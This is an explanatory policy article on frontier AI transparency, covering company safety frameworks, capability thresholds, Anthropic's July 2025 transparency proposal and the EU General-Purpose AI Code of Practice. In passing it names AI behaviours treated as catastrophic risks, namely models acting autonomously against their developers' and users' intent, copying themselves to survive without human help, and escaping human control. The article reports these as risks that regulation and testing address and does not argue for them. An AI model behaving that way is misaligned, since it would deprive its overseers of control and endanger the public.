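# Frontier AI transparency: what developers propose and publish, what the law requires, and how it is put into practice

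## What developers disclosed voluntarily before mid-2025

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, solve mathematics problems or answer scientific questions without special training for any of these tasks. In early 2025 these included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training one takes so much data and computation that only a few companies do it, and they have become the main source of information about what the models can do and what harm they might cause. Frontier AI transparency means that these companies disclose some of that information to the public or to an authority. Before mid-2025, developers made almost all such disclosures voluntarily.

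### What a developer knows

A developer sees its model at stages that nobody else does. Its staff know what went into the training data. They can test a version months before release, including without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Customers see only the finished product. Staff also know how the company uses models it has not released (internal deployment) and how well it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without the safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study for the state's governor, concluded that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

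The gap matters more because no one can predict what a new AI model will be able to do. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car model might turn out to have a dangerous ability that its makers had not planned.

Disclosure gives legislators evidence they need to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. It also gives journalists, academics and civil society groups something to examine, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that these groups are often the first to identify technological harms. Disclosure can also serve as a commitment, because once a company has published what it will do when a model becomes dangerous, others can check whether it does so.

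Developers' voluntary disclosure was still limited in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers and gave them average openness scores of 47% for risks, 31% for the measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models in use. The developers submitted the underlying reports themselves, so the scores measure how much they were willing to publish, not whether it was accurate.

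### The three documents

A safety framework is a company's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that would not have happened without it. The document includes a table of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires.

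A system card accompanies a single model and summarises its tests, their results and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, included trials of how much the model helped novices with biological tasks and a measure of how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In that model's card, published in February 2025, Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4, it reported adding safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

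A risk report, the newest of the three, covers all of a developer's models at a given moment, including those used only inside the company. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's 2023 framework was a designated officer's quarterly internal report to the board on whether the company was carrying out its commitments. Anthropic's public risk report of February 2026 has a section on the risks from automated AI research and development, which METR has reviewed.

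### How a capability threshold works

The capability threshold connects the framework to the tests. It describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the framework requires the developer to have certain safeguards in place or stop.

Anthropic's first framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A program that only plays chess belonged at ASL-1. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2, was for models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but knowledge still too unreliable to be of practical use. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.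 Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level carries two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic committed to having enough security in place that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and a state could do so only at significant expense, since a stolen model is dangerous even if the company never sells it. Before deploying such a model, Anthropic would have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get the model to help with causing a catastrophe, and would deploy it only if they failed. If the company became able to build models before it could meet these conditions, it would pause.

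A model in training might cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation behind a model, adjusted for improvements in technique) and every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a dangerous capability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, the warning test would trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units, just below the warning level, would be tested again before it reached 40, well short of 60.

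The margin is reliable only if the tests reveal what a model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on a generative model's capabilities. If a test fails to draw out an ability, the result is the same as if the model lacked it.

By contrast, the second version of OpenAI's framework requires robust safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

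### From one framework to twelve

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a framework, on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, it hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals would solve safety problems so that they could keep building larger models. The British government took up the approach that autumn. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that it had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit.

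At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies turned the request into a pledge by accepting the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They could share more detailed information with "trusted actors" such as a company's home government. The commitments do not specify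 exactly what those actors should receive, a question discussed in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025).

When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had produced a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

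METR's December 2025 edition identifies nine elements that recur in the twelve frameworks, some of which their authors had revised since the summer.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
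| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | none |

Six of the twelve companies in METR's table have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere has four. The gaps are mostly in the parts of a framework that would constrain a company, namely the conditions for stopping work and the quality of the tests that would trigger them. The companies also address different dangers. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six cover the automation of AI research, and Cohere writes instead about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The table records only whether an element is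 present, so a firm promise to halt counts the same as a weak one.

### What the promises were worth

Much of the wording is vague enough that honest readers could disagree about whether a company has kept its promise. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use them. OpenAI's equivalent for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021, and neither definition quantifies the help.

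Anthropic keeps a more specific list of the weapons-related capabilities that concern it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the company shares this list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Withholding the list is defensible, since it could help someone who wants a weapon, but it means the public sees only the less specific wording.

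*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found commitments too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. This gap is harder to dismiss than the absolute scores, which depend on how strict the graders are, because it compares companies with what their competitors already do.

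The larger problem was that a company could change, ignore or withdraw even a clearly worded framework, probably without legal consequence. Anthropic's board could amend its framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body within the company. METR's *Published company policies* lists three amendments before mid-2025, in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and a comprehensive rewrite followed in February 2026. Revision need not mean bad faith. Anthropic had called the first version its current best guess, and thresholds written in 2023 for models that nobody had yet built were bound to need correction. But a company can use the same procedure to fix a faulty test or to drop an inconvenient promise, and outsiders have no vote on either.

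Early evidence suggested that companies might not keep their commitments. Four major developers agreed at the November 2023 summit to open their models to testing before release. The UK's AI Safety Institute had only this voluntary agreement to rely on. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give it pre-release access, according to a Politico report relayed by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The account is second-hand and describes the situation six months after the agreement, so it may show delay rather than refusal.

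Bommasani and colleagues write that a company may break no existing law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety framework. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reports such a release may have no protection.

### The California Report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that aimed in part at transparency about safety practices, and asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help California find an effective approach. Their working group published the final version of the California Report on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. Under its principle of "trust but verify", policy relies on developers' expertise, because they know their technology best, and gives other people the means to check their claims. This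 principle shaped later policy, including SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues argue largely from history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on that harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues see a narrow similarity with AI companies, which also hold privileged information about their products and have a commercial interest in how others see them. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. Disclosure alone does not solve the problem, since tobacco companies distorted public understanding even after independent studies had appeared.

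Verification therefore needs separate measures. The paper recommends legal protection for independent evaluators, because developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research and researchers who do it anyway risk bans or lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such a safe harbour in March 2024. The paper also suggests that whistleblower protection could cover more than reports of lawbreaking, and proposes a system for reporting harmful incidents to government once a model is in use.

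Critics make the familiar objections that disclosure can expose vulnerabilities, give away trade secrets, slow innovation, or produce paperwork without accountability, which they call "transparency washing". The paper replies that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that current practice is so poor that they could be more open without giving up much else. This reply is convincing for general accounts of tests and safeguards, but weaker for details such as Anthropic's list of weapons capabilities. For such details, the paper allows disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor instead of the public.

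The report's evidence depended on the companies it proposed to check. To show that the risks had grown even since its draft of March 2025, the report quoted system cards, including one from April 2025. In that card OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, though no law required the company to disclose this.

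## Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, clause by clause

On 7 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report, Anthropic asked legislators to turn the voluntary practice into law. Its two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is closer to an outline than a bill. The four parts cover scope, duties before release, publication and enforcement. The accompanying blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), suggests some figures, gives most of Anthropic's reasons, and offers the outline for federal, state or international use.

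In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times against a Senate provision that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years (Fortune, 2025). He called instead for a national transparency standard, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

### Scope

Part I applies to companies that develop frontier models. A legislature would set the thresholds for coverage using some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, annual revenue and research spending. Part I contains no figures, but Anthropic's blog post mentions annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending, as examples from its internal discussions. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment and wanted the thresholds reviewed regularly.

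The word "or" is ambiguous, and the legislature would have to settle its meaning. A young company that earns almost nothing but spends $1 billion a year on chips would be covered if exceeding either figure is enough to bring a company in, but not if falling below either figure is enough for an exemption. Part I would exempt small companies on the basis of "either" revenue or research spending, which fits both readings.

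The outline names two catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a model that causes significant harm by acting autonomously against the intent of its developers and users. It gives no number of deaths or dollar figure for either, although Anthropic's 2023 framework included both.

Neither definition covers a cyberattack such as a criminal using a model to break into a power grid, because the model is doing what its user intends. The omission is odd, because Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, treated cyberattacks as a danger on a par with weapons and reported that the company's models could already assist with many offensive cyber tasks. A company could still include cyber risk in its own framework, and Anthropic added it to the list in its June 2026 proposal.

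### What a company must write, publish and certify

Before it releases a model, a covered developer must "develop and follow" a Secure Development Framework, which is Anthropic's name here for a safety framework. The framework sets out how the company assesses and mitigates "unreasonable" catastrophic risks, an adjective that the outline does not define. Part II has seven minimum standards:

1. The framework identifies the models it applies to.
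2. It describes how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability tests and mitigations.
3. It addresses the process for changing the framework.
4. It identifies a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance.
5. It describes how employees can raise concerns about the framework, and how the company protects them from retaliation.
6. The company confirms separately, before release, that it has implemented the framework.
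7. The company keeps copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years.

Only item 2 concerns the substance of safety, and a description is enough to satisfy it, so a company that planned a single afternoon of testing could comply by describing that plan. Despite the word "Secure" in the name, none of the seven items mentions protecting a model's weights from theft, which eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover. The five-year rule applies to the frameworks but not to the test results, which an investigator would need to tell whether the company had followed its framework.

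Part III would require the company to post its current framework on its public website. When it releases a model, or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, it would have to publish a system card summarising the tests, the results and the mitigations its framework required. It would also have to certify publicly that it has complied with the framework.

The company may redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. It must briefly identify and justify each redaction in the public version. A reader would learn, for example, that a biological test result is missing, and why. But the outline gives no public authority a right to the full text, so nobody outside the company could check the justification. The Seoul commitments at least envisaged companies sharing more with trusted actors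 such as their home governments.

Enforcement takes up three lines. Part IV prohibits "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements about compliance with the framework. The attorney general may seek civil penalties, which are fines without a criminal conviction, for material violations. Companies have a 30-day right to cure, meaning they can avoid the penalty by correcting a violation within that time. Anthropic left open how large the penalties would be, when the 30 days begin, and whether a company can cure an intentionally false statement by correcting it.

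### The offence of lying about one's own standard

Under this design, each company, rather than the law, sets the standard for how safe its models must be. The state can punish a company for lying about whether it met that standard.

American consumer law has long worked this way for privacy. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC's *Enforcing Privacy Promises* describes how the commission has used it against companies that broke the promises in their privacy statements. *FTC and Privacy Common Law* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) counted more than 170 privacy-related complaints. The commission had settled or dropped virtually all of them, only one had led to a judicial opinion, and most companies paid nothing. But the settlements commonly required reporting and audits for up to twenty years, and each later breach could cost a company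 up to $16,000. Anthropic's outline is tougher on a first violation, for which the attorney general could seek a penalty, but it has no comparable audits.

The prohibition would also help protect whistleblowers, a purpose it did not need to serve in privacy law. California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects workers who report a violation of law to the government or inside their company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the statute does not protect workers who report a serious danger when no law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds in tests that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards, and misrepresents the test results in public. They call it "highly uncertain" whether this would be illegal,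 and doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse.

Anthropic intends the false-statement clause to close that gap. Once lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who reports the lie is reporting a violation of law, so existing whistleblower protections apply without a new statute. In Bullock and Arnold's case, this would work only if the company's framework covered cyberattacks, which the outline does not require.

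The clause would also make it easier for employees to hand over evidence. Test results may well be trade secrets, and an employee who discloses them can face a lawsuit or prosecution. According to the Institute for Law & AI, federal law since 2016 has granted immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A false certification would be such a violation, so the immunity could cover an employee who shared test results in this way to report one.

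Nondisclosure agreements remain a problem. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad ones or lose their vested equity, though it apologised when this became public. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that Bullock and Arnold favour, would stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections, but Anthropic's outline has no such rule.

### A company that misses its own test

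Suppose a covered developer promises in its published framework not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until the model's filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing. The filters for its new model block 80%. A competitor has just launched a better product, and the managers want to release the model anyway.

Suppose the company leaves the 80% result out of its system card and certifies compliance as usual. It would then breach the duty to follow its framework (clause II.A), the duty to summarise its test results (III.A.2) and the prohibition on false statements (IV.A). Withholding the certification would also be a breach, because III.A.3 requires it. Section 1102.5 would protect an engineer who saw the result and reported the violation of law.

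**They disclose.** The company reports the 80% figure in its system card and admits that it has departed from its framework. IV.A does not apply because nobody has lied. But the company has still violated II.A, which requires it to follow its framework, and it cannot truthfully certify compliance under III.A.3. The model stays on sale regardless, and whether the company faces a penalty depends on what counts as a "material violation" in IV.B. If the phrase covers every duty in the outline, the attorney general could seek a penalty unless the company improved its filters within 30 days. The blog post suggests a narrower reading, since Anthropic wants enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct". In that case the company would suffer only damage to its reputation.

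**The company weakens the framework first.** It uses the framework's own procedure for changes to lower the figure from 95% to 75%, posts the new version, releases the model and truthfully certifies compliance. This breaches nothing, because Anthropic's outline requires a procedure for changes but does not require the company to announce a change, give reasons, wait, or leave the old version online. An engineer who considers 75% reckless therefore has no violation to report. California's section 1102.5 would not help her, but she might still have protection in Illinois, where, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's statute covers anyone who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety.

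Outsiders could easily miss such a change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, proposes measuring the share of material changes that a developer's own account of a revision does not identify.

The legal risk is therefore greatest for a company that lies and smallest for one that lowers its standard in good time. A company can also protect itself from the start by promising little. If the framework in the example had called for "appropriate" filters instead of 95%, the managers could have released at 80% with little legal risk. In April, Bullock and Arnold (2025) had warned of a similar effect in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argued that a law protecting only employees who report breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They were criticizing the wording of the draft California Report,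 but the warning also applies to Anthropic's clause.

### What the outline leaves out

**Incident reports to government.** The July outline does not require companies to report safety incidents to the government. Its publication duties all attach either to the framework or to the release of a model or capability, so a company would not have to tell any authority if a customer used its model to make a toxin or a thief stole the model's weights. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, describes the transparency approach that Anthropic had supported as including reports of critical safety incidents. That description fits state laws that Anthropic endorsed after publishing the outline, but not the outline itself.

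**Outside evaluation.** Under the proposal, the company tests its own model, writes its own system card and certifies its own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic asked for "some mechanism to verify the accuracy" of companies' statements. The July proposal has no such mechanism, only penalties for false statements that come to light. A company may promise in its framework to use an independent evaluator, and it would then have to do so.

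**Internal deployment.** It is less clear whether the proposal omits internal deployment, because Anthropic did not define deployment. A company must publish the framework under which it is "currently developing and evaluating" models, so the framework can cover unreleased models. But the system card is due at deployment, and the company must confirm before deployment that it has implemented the framework. If deployment means release to customers, a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months without disclosing any test of it. This gap would matter most for autonomous misbehaviour, since a model can cause harm on its developer's computers before any customer has access.

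The proposal gives no one the power to stop a release. A company needs no licence or approval to release a model and does not have to wait, and the only sanction Part IV mentions is a civil penalty.

The outline also lacks a direct ban on retaliation against employees who speak up, though it requires a company to describe how it protects them. In December 2025, Anthropic restated the proposal as a request for federal law and asked Congress to make it illegal to punish employees who raise concerns about violations.

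### Anthropic's reasons for a light design

Anthropic argued that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so a rigid government standard would soon require the wrong tests. It expected agreed safety standards to take months or years to develop and wanted interim measures. It acknowledged disagreement about whether and when models might pose catastrophic risks. Published frameworks and system cards would help legislators decide whether to regulate further.

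Amodei gave a fuller account a year later. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. He said a law written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real sources of danger. He also wrote that many policymakers and companies were hard to convince of anything beyond a hands-off approach, and that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible".

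The political prospects for AI regulation had not improved much by July 2025. SB 1047 had already failed in California, and Anthropic later criticized the bill's prescriptive technical mandates. On the day the proposal appeared, Axios described transparency as a light-touch policy and the Trump administration as uninterested in strict rules.

Scientific uncertainty is a good reason not to write a figure such as 95% into law, but it does little to justify leaving out incident reports or outside evaluation, since both would produce the evidence Anthropic wanted legislators to have. Anthropic probably left them out mainly to keep the burden small and the proposal passable.

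### Objections and replies

Much of the outline restates what Anthropic already did. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) called it "very light on detail" and treated the Secure Development Framework as another term for a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic made the same comparison and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. Anthropic replied that a law would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary. The law would keep companies publishing, but they could still weaken what they promise, as the company in the example did. It would make more difference to developers that had published no framework, if they were large enough to be covered.

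Other critics suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to suit itself. In June, in response to Amodei's article, Reason had argued that an established company asking for regulation would end up with less competition. In October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports the remark and Amodei's reply, which called for "policy over politics" and cited the company's work with federal agencies.

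The July text itself is a better answer. It exempts small companies, so the costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and it does not require newcomers to get a licence. Even in Reason's article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". He objected to fifty separate state laws, which is a fair complaint because Anthropic also offered its proposal to the states. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks warned in August 2026 that a regulatory agency would leave AI models waiting in long queues, but the 2025 outline would not create an agency or make models wait for approval.

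The exemption may be too generous, because Part I excuses small companies however capable their models are. Anthropic assumed that small developers' models carry little risk, and in October 2024 it had estimated that the hardware needed for a base model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a company could spend $400 million a year, earn less than $100 million and stay below both suggested thresholds with a very capable model. Regular reviews would help only if a legislature lowered the thresholds before such a model appeared.

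The most serious objection is that each company sets its own standards. Anthropic raised it first, writing in October 2024 that companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices" and that transparency alone would not prevent this. It suggested that a regulator could decide which threats a framework must address and require a reasonable response, or specify the standards outright. Government could also compare the frameworks and hold a company to account if its own fell obviously below the best practice of its peers. The July outline retains only the two named risks and the word "unreasonable" from these suggestions.

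Anthropic replied in July that publication would let the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* showed that published frameworks can be compared, but most scored poorly, so publication had not yet pushed most companies towards the industry's best practice. Comparing promises is also easier than comparing conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of developers' compliance with their frameworks as still limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

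The reply is stronger as an argument about timing. In mid-2025 no regulator could have said with much confidence how well a filter had to perform to be acceptable. A law that made every large developer publish its own figure would have shown legislators how much practice varied. But it would not have restrained a company that published a weak promise and kept it. By June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had conceded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

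## The EU Code of Practice: disclosure to a regulator, July 2025 to late 2026

On 10 July 2025, three days after Anthropic published its two-page outline, the European Union released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is far more detailed and sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Anthropic wanted companies to post their safety frameworks and test summaries online, but companies that sign the Code publish a summary and send most of their disclosures in confidence to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission that can ask them questions.

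### The Act and the Code

Unlike the voluntary Code, the Act is binding. Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) falls into this group. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks these models' developers must address covers cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The list is longer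 than Anthropic's and includes cyberattacks, which the July outline omits.

The computation threshold ignores revenue, so the EU rules can cover a company too small for Anthropic's suggested thresholds.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts drew up the text, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that companies could use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Under Commission guidelines quoted by Chan (2026) in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it should explain how its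 own measures meet its obligations, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies without a model with systemic risk may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, so a signature does not show that a company has such a model.

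### What the AI Office receives

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a safety framework. The framework must state the criteria, divided into tiers, by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards each tier would require. The company also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and describes whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decision to proceed. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. At least once a year, the company assesses whether the framework is still adequate and records any failure to follow it.

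Every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Anthropic's outline would let a company lower its required filter rate from 95% to 75% just before a release without announcing it. Under the Code, a signatory that did this would have to send the AI Office the new version and its reasons within five business days. It would also have to defend 75% as "state of the art", the Code's minimum for a framework. The Code doesn't set a filter rate, so the company and the regulator would have to argue about what "state of the art" means.

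The Safety and Security Model Report resembles a system card but contains much more evidence. In it, the company explains in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what conditions its justification would no longer hold. The company reports all test results relevant to those risks and describes how it drew out the model's full capability. For each relevant test, it supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, though the regulator still relies on the company to draw the samples honestly. The report also describes the limits of the safeguards, includes any available reports by independent evaluators, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

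The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Companies also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The procedure doesn't require the AI Office to approve a release, so a company can launch a model before the office has read the report.

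The AI Office has only partial visibility into internal deployment. Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout development, and their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using themselves. But a company has to submit a model report only when it places a model on the market. If it uses a powerful model solely for its own research, the AI Office may learn of this indirectly, because the report on a released model must mention other AI models that the company intends to use to develop the released model further.

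Unlike Anthropic's outline, the Code requires incident reports, and the deadline depends on the harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
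| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time for the first report runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The report gives the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. A root-cause analysis can follow later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a model escapes but harms nobody, no separate deadline applies, but the company may have to reassess its framework and update its model report.

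### Describing how a model should behave

In the model report, the company must also describe how it intends the model to operate. Developers often call this description a model specification. It covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before a user types anything. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published examples.

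The Code does not specify how detailed the description must be. Alan Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argued in March 2026 that the description is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards fit the risks. On this reading, a company has to include any detail that could significantly change those risks. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. Such facts could help an attacker, but they can also educate people and help defenders.

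Chan applies the same test to conflicts between principles. A model told to be honest and also to withhold dangerous information needs a rule for which takes priority, but a company could not reasonably document every possible conflict among dozens of principles. Chan would require companies to document only the conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk.

He also concludes that companies must submit the system prompts for all their own products, because the same model may have different instructions in a chat app and in the version sold to programmers. At the time, xAI published its prompts for Grok 4 and Anthropic published the prompts for its web and mobile apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none.

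The AI Office could check such a specification for gaps. If a company advertises a model's ability to work alone but its specification doesn't mention autonomy, Chan suggests that officials ask whether the omission was deliberate. These criteria are one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office could read the Code differently. Even a complete specification describes only the behavior the company intended, so officials would still need to test whether the model behaves that way.

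### What the public can see

The Code commits signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic's outline would require a company to identify and justify each redaction. The Code's publication measure does not require this, and it does not cover incident reports.

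As a result, outsiders can conclude little from a missing document. METR found in December 2025 that Mistral AI, a signatory of the Code, had published no framework. Mistral might have sent one to the AI Office, or it might have had no model that required one.

The Transparency chapter gives the public even less information. Signatories complete a Model Documentation Form for each general-purpose model, except free open-source models without systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form covers licensing, technical specifications, uses, datasets, and computing and energy use, and companies keep it for at least ten years. Businesses that build on the model can request information from the form, as can the AI Office and national authorities, but journalists and academics have no equivalent right. The AI Office and national authorities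 must state the legal basis for their requests, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator has a clear advantage for dangerous details, such as Anthropic's unpublished list of weapons capabilities. An official who doubts a test result can ask for more samples, while a reader of a redacted system card can only accept or distrust the company's reason for the redaction.

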